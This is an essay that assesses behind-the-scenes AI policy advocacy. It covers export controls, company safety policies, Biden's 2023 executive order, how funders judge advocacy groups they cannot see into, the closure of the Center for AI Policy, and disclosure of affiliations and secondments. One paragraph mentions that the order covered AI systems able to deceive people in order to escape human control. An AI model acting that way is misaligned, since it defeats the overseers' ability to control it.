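Luke Muehlhauser's team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended grants for AI policy. While the EU's Code of Practice was still a draft, he argued in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft Code, companies' own safety policies, and American export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, though he called these only "arguably" progress.

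A critic replied that these efforts had probably done harm overall. The critic thought the export controls were helping to drive an arms race with China, and that the company policies had achieved little while delaying regulation that didn't rely on companies to supervise themselves. The critic also called the 2023 order, which wasn't on Muehlhauser's list, a major cause of political polarisation. The critic repeatedly described this assessment as a guess and was least sure about the order.

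The critic thought secrecy was part of the cause because people who couldn't openly say they feared extinction attached their proposals to more familiar and more partisan concerns about technology, and both fell when power changed hands. The three claims need separate evidence. Whether these people should have been open about their motives is also an ethical question.

**Export controls.** In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls seem to have intensified the AI race between the two countries, though they can't have started it, because China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In December 2024, a day after the US widened the controls, China banned exports to the US of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips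 that the US was willing to sell. This suggests that the controls had strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency, and that easing them wouldn't reverse it.

Heramb Podar, whose comments appear in *At this point, we need an 80k page*, calls the controls a step in the right direction but thinks they make China more likely to treat AI as a race.

The controls did, however, make computing power harder to get. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls also didn't stop the American and Chinese governments from holding official talks on AI in May 2024 or endorsing human control over nuclear launch decisions that November. They probably made the rivalry worse and slowed Chinese developers at the same time. Whether that is good depends on how much an assessor values a slower rival compared with a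 more trusting one. American defence officials also had their own military reasons for wanting the controls, so safety advocates may deserve only a little of the credit or blame.

**Company safety policies.** Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023. It set out which dangerous abilities the company would test for and what safeguards it would need before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The critic's doubts about how much these policies achieve are reasonable, because a company can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, lets the company relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

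The evidence that these policies delayed regulation is weaker. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act three months after Anthropic published its policy. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

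Defenders can fairly say that the voluntary policies gave legislators something to make compulsory. Critics could answer that companies still write the frameworks, so the law relies on the same self-supervision that the policies made normal. To decide between them, an assessor would need to know whether California could have passed a law with external standards in 2025. The veto suggests it couldn't, at least under that governor.

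The argument that Biden's 2023 executive order polarised AI safety starts with the Republican Party's July 2024 platform, which called the order dangerous and promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Leicht observed that politicians who heard a safety proposal afterwards tended to ask whether the other side had wanted it the year before. An executive order also needs no opposition votes, so nobody had to persuade any Republicans to support it.

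The order combined different kinds of risk, as the critic complained. It had sections on civil rights and workers, and its definition of the most powerful models covered systems that could deceive people to escape human control. Caleb W cited that definition in *Michael Kratsios strikes me as the person most worth keeping an eye* to dispute a claim that the order hardly touched on extinction. The definition makes the order more relevant to the risks safety groups care about, but covering both subjects in one order also makes it easier for an opponent to dismiss them together.

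Later events suggest that the damage was limited and that Biden's order did not make AI safety permanently unacceptable to Republicans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine powerful models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes this as a fundamental shift from Trump's earlier hands-off approach. Steve Bannon and dozens of other Trump supporters had wanted the testing to be compulsory.

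It may still have caused a delay. The White House had no comparable process for more than 16 months between the revocation and Trump's order. Much of that gap would probably have occurred anyway, because many Republicans disliked regulation and wanted to undo whatever Biden had done. An advocate who was still meeting Republican staff in 2025 found that they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear Trump's position. The advocate thought it had been careless to push for an order that only one party supported.

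Funding may also have contributed to the polarisation. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures, the main donor his organisation advised, didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that other donors were willing to pay for such work, but that there were too few promising projects. Critics replied that founders are less likely to start projects that the largest donor won't support, so the donor's preferences could have caused the shortage. If they are right, some of the polarisation came from who got money and would have happened whether the groups worked in public or in private.

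### The reply about margins

One defender objected that the critic had judged whole policies rather than what the quiet workers had added to them. The defender cited Germany's support for solar power in the early 2000s, which helped make solar panels cheap around the world. Germany's energy policy also restricted nuclear power, but the people who pushed for solar didn't have to support that. They were only choosing whether the flawed policy would include support for solar.

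This is a strong reply in RAND's case. The White House would almost certainly have issued an order on AI without RAND's help, and Republicans would have attacked it for its sections on civil rights anyway. RAND is responsible for the backlash only to the extent that the reporting rule, or RAND's involvement, made the attack worse. Cruz's letter shows that the involvement gave opponents some extra material. The critic had partly anticipated this reply. He or she called the EU's AI Act very bad overall but conceded that the effect of helping to draft it was much harder to estimate.

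However, if everyone who helped with a harmful policy can say that it would have existed without them, nobody can be blamed for it. The reply also assumes that advisers affect only the clause they worked on. A respected safety group that helps to draft one section may make the whole text look more credible, or give officials a reason to stop looking for something better. A commenter under Segerie's post worries that insiders who have earned trust by offering political cover will end up slowing change down, and would prefer them to argue openly for what they believe. An assessor should therefore ask what the group did about the parts of the policy it disliked. A group that objected to those parts in writing has a much better claim to be judged only on its own clause.

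### Did public pressure or private work move policy?

Muehlhauser and his critic disagree less than they seem to about the importance of public argument. Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing AI risk, and wanted people with alarming views to state them "loudly and repeatedly". But he thought public argument was only a small part of the work needed for concrete progress. The critic thought much of the private work could achieve little until public argument had succeeded. Segerie answered a similar objection by saying that someone still had to act on the opportunities public pressure had created. That answer is compatible with both views.

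If a policy needed both public pressure and private work, neither can be singled out as the cause, and the Shapley value always assigns each half the credit. It is more useful to ask which was scarcer at the time, because extra effort there would have changed the outcome.

The British summit on AI safety in November 2023 shows how hard it is to judge what behind-the-scenes work achieved. Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Six days later, hundreds of researchers and executives published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak responded to it publicly. He announced the summit the following week. Leicht credits Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates, but the timing is just as consistent with the public statement having prompted the summit. The two efforts also overlapped, because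 the company heads who attended the meeting signed the statement.

In some cases it is clearer whether private work or public pressure caused a change. Hardly anyone outside the field has heard of the Hiroshima questionnaire, so public pressure is unlikely to explain why it covers whistleblowers. Private work can evidently change an obscure text without much help from the public. By contrast, Segerie thinks child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mainly because the public cares about it, not because experts ranked it first. He also thinks opposition to data centres in the US can cancel out the gains from $200 million of political spending by the industry. An early draft of his post said that the general public had no power, but he later withdrew that claim.

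Insiders can also use public opinion. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French supporters of red lines for AI outnumbered opponents by nine to one. Segerie cites it to assure political advisers that they can safely back such limits. The poll might never change a vote, but it makes these private conversations more persuasive, so an assessor who examined only the conversations would give them too much credit.

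Events sometimes matter more than either kind of work. Segerie thinks Mythos did more to alert policymakers than any open letter, though mostly to cyberattacks and much less to biological weapons or loss of control. Trump's 2026 order is likewise mainly about cybersecurity. Leicht had warned in 2025 that safety advocates couldn't rely on a disaster to revive interest in their cause. A demonstration of what a model could do was enough to get the order drafted, and people with private access to Trump then influenced when he signed it and how long the government could keep a model.

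## Deciding what to fund when the work cannot be shown

Donors usually have to decide what to fund before anyone knows whether a policy will change. They can't pay for dozens of interviews about every grant, and a group seeking funding may be unable to show them its best work. The best-known advice is to learn to judge the people doing the work instead of measuring their individual efforts.

### Judging advocates instead of acts

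Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at a large foundation, made this argument in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in 2011. Foundations already had good tools for evaluating services. A food bank can count the breakfasts it serves, and if a job-training class works in one city, a funder can try it in another. Teles and Schmitt thought these tools were almost useless for advocacy, because a campaign can seem to achieve nothing for years and then suddenly win. A funder can't tell from its progress so far how close it is to succeeding.

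Teles and Schmitt compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health-care reform spent decades on research, coalitions and grassroots work, failed in the early 1990s, and won in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions also worked for more than a decade, with help from large companies and a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suspected that the difference might be mostly luck, in which case a funder would gain little by copying the winners' tactics.

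Opponents also adapt to tactics that work. Flooding Congress with phone calls used to be an effective show of mass support, but it became nearly useless once everyone did it. Interim targets can mislead too. A victory in one state may be a fluke, and a small law may persuade politicians they have dealt with a problem, which makes a larger law harder to pass.

Teles and Schmitt therefore proposed evaluating advocates instead of acts of advocacy. They would look mainly for strategic capacity, meaning an organisation's ability to think and act together, notice political changes and adapt to them. Signs of it include recruiting good people, gathering reliable information and dropping methods that no longer work. A written plan is weaker evidence because it covers only what the group will do if events go as expected.

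They would also ask what people who work on the same policy think of the group. Rivalry or friendship can bias the answers, but Teles and Schmitt believe that people in a policy network generally know whose work is good and whom officials take seriously. They may share this only with someone they trust, so a consultant hired for one evaluation will probably hear less than a grant officer who has known them for years.

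Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who reads official statistics knowing they have gaps, trusts some insiders more than others, and learns even from statements that are probably lies. Teles and Schmitt also praise conservative American foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what grantees wrote instead of asking them for metrics. A funder of quiet work could likewise read old memos.

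Because nobody knows in advance which strategy will work, they would spread money across many groups and judge the whole portfolio over the longest practical period. A few notable successes could then justify many failures. Waiting also shows whether a success lasts. The American tax reform of 1986 seemed momentous but was later undone bit by bit.

The two men looked back on the article in a 2023 interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Teles said groups could use it as a shield against unreasonable demands, such as proof in advance that a campaign would succeed within two or three years. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Chance mostly decides when the gun fires, but the advocate has to have loaded a bullet. He therefore thinks people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

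Teles wants groups to measure what helps them improve, much as armies write after-action reports, but he worries that these figures will be used as an audit once a donor sees them. Schmitt added that funders should use evaluations to answer questions they actually have, since many evaluations only justify what someone already thinks. Both men now care more about building lasting institutions than meeting short-term goals.

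If the roulette comparison is right, a group can't choose when its opportunity comes, but it can prepare. A donor can check whether the group has a draft bill ready, staff who understand the bill, and officials who return their calls.

### Where trained judgement goes wrong

Three consultants, Nathan Huttner, Jason Blau and Ivan Barkhorn, replied to the article in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. They cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition when their environment is predictable enough and they get long practice in it. Chess players have both, but advocates work on unpredictable campaigns that may last for years. An advocate who has just won with a publicity campaign may also overrate publicity the next time.

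The consultants would support intuition by scoring nine conditions from 1 to 5. Three affect whether an idea reaches the agenda: a working institution, a good moment and a feasible solution. Five affect whether officials adopt it: a flexible plan, strong leaders, influential allies, a mobilised public and champions inside government. The last is whether someone is able and willing to implement it. They average the scores within each stage and use them to estimate:

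**chance of success = chance of reaching the agenda × chance of adoption × chance of implementation**

Suppose these chances are 80%, 50% and 75%, which gives an overall chance of 30%. A campaign that would raise the chance of adoption from 50% to 70% would raise the overall chance to 42%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The return on a grant is this gain multiplied by the policy's benefit and divided by the campaign's cost.

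A group trying to limit oil-shale leasing in the American West used this method and estimated that its work raised the chance of success from about one in five to one in two. The scoring also led its staff to notice that the insiders they were trying to win over had no authority to make the change. Nobody could check the estimates, so this discovery is a better argument for the method.

The method is less suitable for behind-the-scenes work. A nonprofit advising one official on a reporting deadline would score lower for not mobilising the public, even though it doesn't need to.

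Relying on a trusted evaluator has a different weakness, which is that the evaluator may know a group well and still misjudge it because they share its mistakes. Someone who has spent years earning advocates' trust has probably made friends among them and absorbed their ideas about what good work looks like. AI policy is also a small field in which people move between nonprofits and funders.

The portfolio argument can also excuse any failure unless the funder says in advance how many successes to expect. Suppose a funder makes 60 grants and none changes a policy. If each grant had a 5% chance of success, the probability that all 60 would fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so an observer should strongly suspect that the funder chose badly. But if the funder now says that each grant had only a 1% chance, that probability rises to 55%, and the same record looks normal. Writing down the 5% estimate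 beforehand would prevent the funder from changing it to fit the results.

### How funders of AI policy work decide

Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people, who agreed very little on which goals would do more good than harm. His team therefore mostly funded research, training and advice for people who might be influential later, along with a few goals it was confident about. In effect, it backed people before anyone could agree on what they should achieve, much as Teles and Schmitt recommend. By 2023, he tentatively supported some specific policies.

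Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for AI governance lists criteria for judging applications, including the applicant's theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to the result), track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks. Staff weigh these "holistically", so an applicant can't work out a score. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, has said that staff often disagree about which grants are good enough and that they have never decided by majority vote.

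Other funders also rely heavily on judgement:

- ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives theory of change and track record as criteria too, but the fund will support sufficiently promising work even if the case for it is vaguer. This helps quiet groups, though it also helps groups that are vague because they have no plan.
- At the Long-Term Future Fund, one person investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and colleagues may add their own scores. The fund raised its threshold from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. The number makes it easier to compare applications, but the fund has no shared rules for choosing it.
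- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says it gives them numerical predictions about the grants it recommends. Publishing how often these come true would tell smaller donors how far to trust its judgement.

One fund manager suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later concluded that accurate estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to use their best judgement.

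According to the post *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, Coefficient Giving and Longview often write about their decisions, but most reasoning about grants in the field stays private. Even published grants are easy to overlook, since the post missed several large AI policy grants until a reader pointed them out.

Public reviewers of charities fill part of the gap. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) draws on two funding rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor to AI safety, and marks the groups he is most confident about. He encourages readers to support causes they think are better, "especially if they're illegible or obscure", without waiting for his approval. This is good advice for donors who know an obscure group well, but it doesn't help other donors assess one.

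Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, reviewed AI policy groups in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) and again in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He calls his reviews "shallow", and an outsider working alone can learn only so much. Larger donors can get more help. A former employee of an AI policy group offered donors considering gifts of at least $100,000 an introduction to a private adviser, but could offer smaller donors only an informal group for sharing recommendations.

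### What an annual report shows

A good annual report lets an outsider check a lot about an organisation, but not necessarily whether it influenced anyone. GovAI is a research group that advises governments and AI companies. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names its main funders and lists 28 papers and reports, which anyone can look up. It also shows that GovAI spent $11.9 million, almost double the previous year's total, and had its first audit, which covered its 2024 accounts.

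Some of the policy work is easy to confirm. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. A British minister spoke at a GovAI event on 10 November 2025, so an assessor could look for it in the minister's published diary. But Anderljung's role as vice-chair doesn't show which parts of the Code he changed.

GovAI also gave AI companies feedback on their safety policies, but the report doesn't name the companies or say whether they followed the advice. GovAI held two closed meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. There are good reasons for this confidentiality, but outsiders can confirm only that GovAI had access to influential people.

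Even simple numbers need checking, since the director's introduction says 74 people took part in the three-month fellowship in 2025, while a later page says 81. GovAI also reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show how much the fellowship helped. GovAI had 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, and people selected from so many applicants might have found such jobs anyway.

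### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It began in June 2023 and never had more than ten full-time employees. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month, and its executive director appealed publicly for donations. It had stopped operating by the end of June.

The director's appeal gave unusually detailed evidence of the group's work:

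| What CAIP claimed | What an outsider could check | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 406 meetings with congressional offices | Very little, as freedom of information law doesn't cover Congress | What the staff did afterwards |
| Three offices accepted its edits to their bills | Nothing, because CAIP kept their names secret | Whether the edits would have happened anyway |
| It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three offices quoted it in press releases | The press releases | Whether its support won any votes |
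| A congressman's letter to AI companies echoed its candidate survey | The wording of the letter and survey | Whether he took the wording from the survey |
| Press coverage of AI safety groups became friendlier | The articles | How much of the change was due to CAIP |

The three edits were probably the best evidence of influence. By CAIP's account, one gave a safety office more powers and another protected safety officials' financial independence. The director said that naming the offices involved would seriously breach Washington's norms, which is believable. But CAIP could have shown its emails and the drafts from before and after to one independent reviewer, who could have confirmed the edits without naming anyone. None of the three bills passed, so even a perfect record would have shown influence only on the drafts.

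A former employee who wrote about the closure was more cautious than the director. Asked whether the work had made a difference, he said "we don't really know". He thought CAIP had been building relationships that would have mattered in a crisis. Teles values this kind of preparation, but nobody can yet judge it by results.

The director blamed the closure mainly on funders. CAIP had hired people when money was easy to raise in 2024, and its funding then fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down, and he said none gave specific criticisms. He argued that funders favoured research over advocacy because they employed too many researchers and too few people with political experience, and had no formal scoring rules.

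Open Philanthropy was more specific in its rejection letter than he suggested. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and said CAIP's lobbying record, though better than expected, wasn't strong enough. It also said money for groups like CAIP was scarce. American donors can't deduct gifts to such lobbying groups from their taxes, and many foundations can't support them at all. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

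Other explanations concern CAIP itself. The former employee wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked a clear direction, and that two members of the founding team had left early. One, a co-founder, had found political change harder than he expected. The director agreed that this counted against CAIP but thought funders gave it too much weight.

Some of the funders may have relied on the same few people. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund told CAIP, "I'm not a DC insider", and admitted to mostly deferring to people in Washington. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had worked at CAIP until February 2024. He probably knew more about its problems than any outsider, but he also had a personal history with it.

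This affects how much a donor should infer from eight refusals. Suppose each funder would turn down a good advocacy group 60% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. If all eight judged independently, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.8)⁸, or about 0.1, and a donor who was 50% confident that the group is good should drop to 9%. If all eight relied on the same opinion, the ratio is 0.75, and the donor should drop only to 43%.

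Dickens had ranked CAIP among his top candidates in 2024 and gave it $10,000 after the appeal, although he said he hadn't reassessed the field since making that ranking. A commenter warned that when every large funder has rejected a group, they may know of problems they won't publish. Both positions are reasonable, because the public evidence doesn't show whether CAIP was a good group that ran out of money or a mediocre one that funders were right to drop.

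### Legibility bias and the opposite risk

Segerie's warning about legibility bias implies that funders will favour groups whose work is easy to count. CAIP is a poor example of this, because it lost its funding despite 406 meetings, 46 media appearances and 122 blog posts. Muehlhauser's praise for behind-the-scenes work also suggests that at least one major funder values work the public can't see.

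The former CAIP employee was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave him a best guess of 2.5%. He acknowledged that funders don't publish all their grants and may be especially reluctant to publish political ones. The figure may therefore be low partly because quiet work is hard to count. Tax rules and a preference for research could also explain a low share without any bias against hidden work.

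CAIP's director wanted funders to adopt written scoring rules, like those he had used to evaluate homeless shelters, and to explain any decision to overrule the score. The rules would award points for things such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar. This would make favouritism harder but probably increase legibility bias. Counting a shelter's clean beds works because providing them is part of the shelter's purpose, whereas a meeting is useful only if it leads to something. A funder objected that advocates would schedule useless meetings to earn points. The director proposed scoring the quality of meetings too, but judging quality requires knowing what people said in them.

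Accepting secrecy as an excuse carries the opposite risk, because a weak group can say that its best work is confidential as easily as a strong one can. If donors stop asking for evidence, they will also attract groups that have none. But a group that has to keep a memo from newspapers can usually still show it to one reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential. Unless the work is classified, a donor can let a group keep its evidence unpublished and still require it to show that evidence to someone.

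### A procedure for a donor without inside access

1. Decide how much of the budget can go to work whose results may never be public. Write down how many of these grants should succeed, by when, and what would count as success.
2. Read the group's work. Ask for several old memos that are no longer sensitive, including one that officials ignored. They should be accurate, ask for something specific and suit the official who received them.
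3. Choose five factual claims from the group's reports and check them. The donor should do the choosing, and one serious error is a reason to check many more.
4. Ask what the group changed after a failure. A specific answer, such as a proposal it dropped or an official it stopped pursuing, is some evidence of strategic capacity.
5. Speak to people the group didn't recommend, including someone who turned it down and someone from another policy area. If other funders have rejected it, ask whether they examined the work themselves or relied on someone else's opinion.
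6. For a large grant, pay an independent reviewer to inspect a random sample of the group's confidential records. CAIP's director estimated that a professional analyst could run a grant round in three months for about $50,000, which several donors could share. If the group won't allow any private inspection, treat its secret achievements as unproven.
7. Give the money in stages, and agree beforehand on what the group should have ready by each date, such as a draft bill or a new contact in a ministry. Don't require a law to pass by then, because that depends too much on luck. If the group needs a minimum sum to survive, promise the money only if other donors supply the rest.
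8. If a review would cost too much for the size of the gift, give through a fund whose staff can see the private evidence, and ask how its past predictions turned out. If the fund won't say, choose a group whose work is public enough to judge directly.

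## Who can hold quiet policy work to account

A large donor can demand to see a group's confidential records, but most people affected by AI policy have no such leverage. To hold someone to account, you have to find out what they did and be able to do something about it if it was wrong. Few people can do both with private policy work:

- Voters can remove a minister who signs a bad rule, but not the nonprofit or company that drafted it, and they rarely learn who that was.
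- Legislators can question officials and sometimes compel documents, but the same groups may be advising them too.
- Funders can stop paying. But they usually share the group's aims, so they are more likely to notice incompetence than harm to people with other aims. A company's shareholders may even profit from the harm.
- Allied groups often hear about a blunder first and share the damage, but have no authority over whoever caused it.

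### The missing correction loop

A commenter under Segerie's post, who works closely with people in French AI policy, objected that nothing corrects invisible work when it is bad, because nobody criticises it or sees it fail, and nobody's reputation suffers. The commenter added that if only three or four people in a government matter, as Segerie says, one poor intervention can close off every other group's access to them, and those groups may never learn why.

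A group deciding whether to send a hasty memo has little reason to count the damage to other groups. Suppose the memo is worth 1 point to the group, but has a 10% chance of making the official stop listening to all ten groups in the field, each of which values its access at 3 points. The group's own expected loss is 0.3 points, so it sends the memo, even though the ten groups together expect to lose 3 points.

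Segerie had already replied to a milder version of the objection, which was about inexperienced people playing politics. He said that most of his post was about how to avoid this by being a useful assistant instead of using the bazooka, and that CeSIA takes advice from politically experienced people. He also said that anyone can check the specific results he credits to CeSIA, or soon will be able to. His reply addresses the risk of tactless advisers better than the risk of mistaken ones. An official may welcome an assistant's help for years without noticing that the advice is bad, and confirming that CeSIA's section is in the UNESCO report wouldn't show that the section is any good.

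The commenter overstates the problem slightly, because officials do stop returning calls, but they rarely explain why. Open criticism is much more useful, as this exchange shows. The commenter doubted that CeSIA had caused the results it claimed, Segerie added his note about not being in most of the rooms, and the commenter said this resolved most of the worry. That could happen only because Segerie had published the list.

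Groups could get some of this criticism without publishing their memos. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA publishes the lessons without names. A trusted outsider could similarly ask officials which briefings were inaccurate or unwelcome, and share the answers with every group that relies on those officials.

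### Hiding affiliations

Some people who do quiet policy work hide their connections as well as their memos. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a 2023 dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and a former employee of the AI company Conjecture who had moved to Washington. They discuss people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety.

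The former Conjecture employee said that a few friends in AI governance had planned to downplay the friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other, and had asked the employee to do the same. Refusing would have looked disloyal. Habryka had often heard a more serious claim, that people in Washington were recruiting others from the movement into important policy jobs, asking them to keep quiet about how close they were, and punishing those who talked. This claim is second-hand and includes no names, so we can't tell from it how common the practice was. Habryka pointed out that such secrecy would also hide any problems it caused.

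Habryka's view had hardened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and had pushed for a US law on digital commodities. From talking to people who seemed well informed, Habryka thought Bankman-Fried wanted to capture the regulator and was less than a year from succeeding. This is hard to verify, but Habryka's main point doesn't depend on it. He noticed some differences between Bankman-Fried's methods and those of others in the movement, but couldn't really tell them apart. A senator's staff would find it even harder, so he argued that after FTX the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom.

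Habryka also feared a backlash like Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists in the 1950s. If people discovered that a close-knit group with a strong ideology had gained power in government, and couldn't tell who belonged to it, they might decide that "paranoia is really the only option". Both speakers were glad that Politico had reported on the network's influence. The former Conjecture employee thought the exposure had done very little to block anyone's work so far. Senator Cruz's inquiries the following year suggest this was too optimistic, though they were far milder than McCarthy's.

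The former Conjecture employee also gave reasons for discretion. The employee thought some of the movement's bad reputation was unfair, such as the idea that it served billionaires' selfish interests, and that journalists could distort an honest statement. Fears about AI takeover also take a long time to explain, and a congressional office had reportedly taken someone less seriously for mentioning extinction. As a compromise, the employee suggested that people may avoid raising their affiliations, but should answer honestly if asked and never ask others to downplay them. Habryka thought that active concealment needs a much better excuse than believing one's critics are wrong. In his view, people are justified in it only if they seriously expect their critics to do something quite unreasonable, as gay people and political dissidents often have.

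The compromise works well for friendships but less well for money and motives. An official who has never heard of a funder won't ask about it. An official who reads a memo about terrorists misusing AI won't guess that its author mainly fears extinction, and may adopt a small measure that the author considers hopelessly inadequate. An adviser could prevent both problems by stating, in one sentence each, who pays for the work and what worries the adviser most, and could still keep the rest of the memo private.

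People who know enough to criticise a private network are often the least free to do so. Habryka, for example, considered publishing an overview of the network that named people and organisations, but he expected to make a lot of enemies and had promised to keep too many secrets to write it easily.

### Senator Cruz's inquiries

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had no such ties. In July 2024 he wrote to four agencies about AI staff paid by other organisations (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). He wanted to know who had done the work under Biden's AI order, which had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House had said in April that agencies had met every deadline so far, but they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs.

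It was a good question, because agencies don't have to report these secondments to the government's personnel office. Cruz noted in his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the foundation wanted money to help support 1,630 such positions but hadn't said which organisations the people would come from or what they would work on. It hadn't answered his staff's earlier questions either. He asked for each person's title, office and duties, and a copy of each secondment agreement. A good public register would contain much the same information.

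Cruz wrote that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government, but his examples were two wealthy people, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had reportedly funded staff. Their interests may overlap with those of companies they have invested in, but that doesn't show that any company directed the staff.

In September Cruz wrote to RAND, which he thought had played an outsized role in drafting the order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he asked RAND to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order, everyone it had since hired from the government, and anyone whose work at RAND another organisation had paid for. RAND could have answered these questions without revealing any of its advice. But Cruz also accused the administration of wanting to use AI rules to spy on Americans,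 which gave RAND reason to expect that he would use its answers in further attacks.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires people who do political work in the US for a foreign organisation to disclose it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz wrote that GovAI's American branch had only a "virtual office" and that its staff had lobbied in Washington. He also pointed out that GovAI had commented on agencies' proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and co-hosted a conference with the British government's AI institute. Much of this was already public. Cruz would have had far less to cite against a foreign group that relied on phone calls, so an investigator who relies on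 public evidence can end up punishing openness.

Cruz also had little power to make anyone answer, because his party was in the minority and a minority senator can't normally issue a subpoena alone. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order. Politicians have the most reason to investigate policies they dislike, so advisers who please the party in power may never face such questions.

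### Benjamin Buchanan's secondment

Freedom of information requests later revealed more about one of these arrangements. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that Jason Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, had used the secondment law to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, a technology policy centre Matheny had founded at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged Trump to keep them.

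Several of these ties are weak evidence that an investor bought a policy, though they suggest it when listed together. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so no donor paid for his time in the White House. Anthropic wrote to Trump more than two years after the first controls, and a company can support a policy that it had no part in making.

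Buchanan said that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that throughout his career he had wanted America to lead the world in AI. He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts in this way. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that his and Matheny's ties to CSET don't mean donors dictated their views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

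A different complaint still holds despite that caution. If a donor can pay for years of work by people with one view of AI, a president who needs an expert will find more candidates who hold that view. Nobody has to follow a donor's orders for this to happen, and ethics rules about an official's own finances don't prevent it. The best safeguard is probably to disclose each secondment and the employer's main funders when the secondment begins. In this case the documents became public almost four years after Matheny left the White House, too late for anyone to use them to question the appointment while he held it.

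In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. His charity now profits instead of him if Anthropic does well.

### OpenAI's letter and its subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI privately tried to influence a California law while demanding to know how its critics had done the same. During negotiations over SB 53, the AI safety law that Governor Newsom signed that September, OpenAI wrote to his office proposing that the state treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a former AI policy researcher made the letter public online in early September. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel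 of Encode, argued that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important duties. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company hadn't opposed the bill and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards". Because the letter came out before Newsom signed the bill, people could compare the two while there was still time to object.

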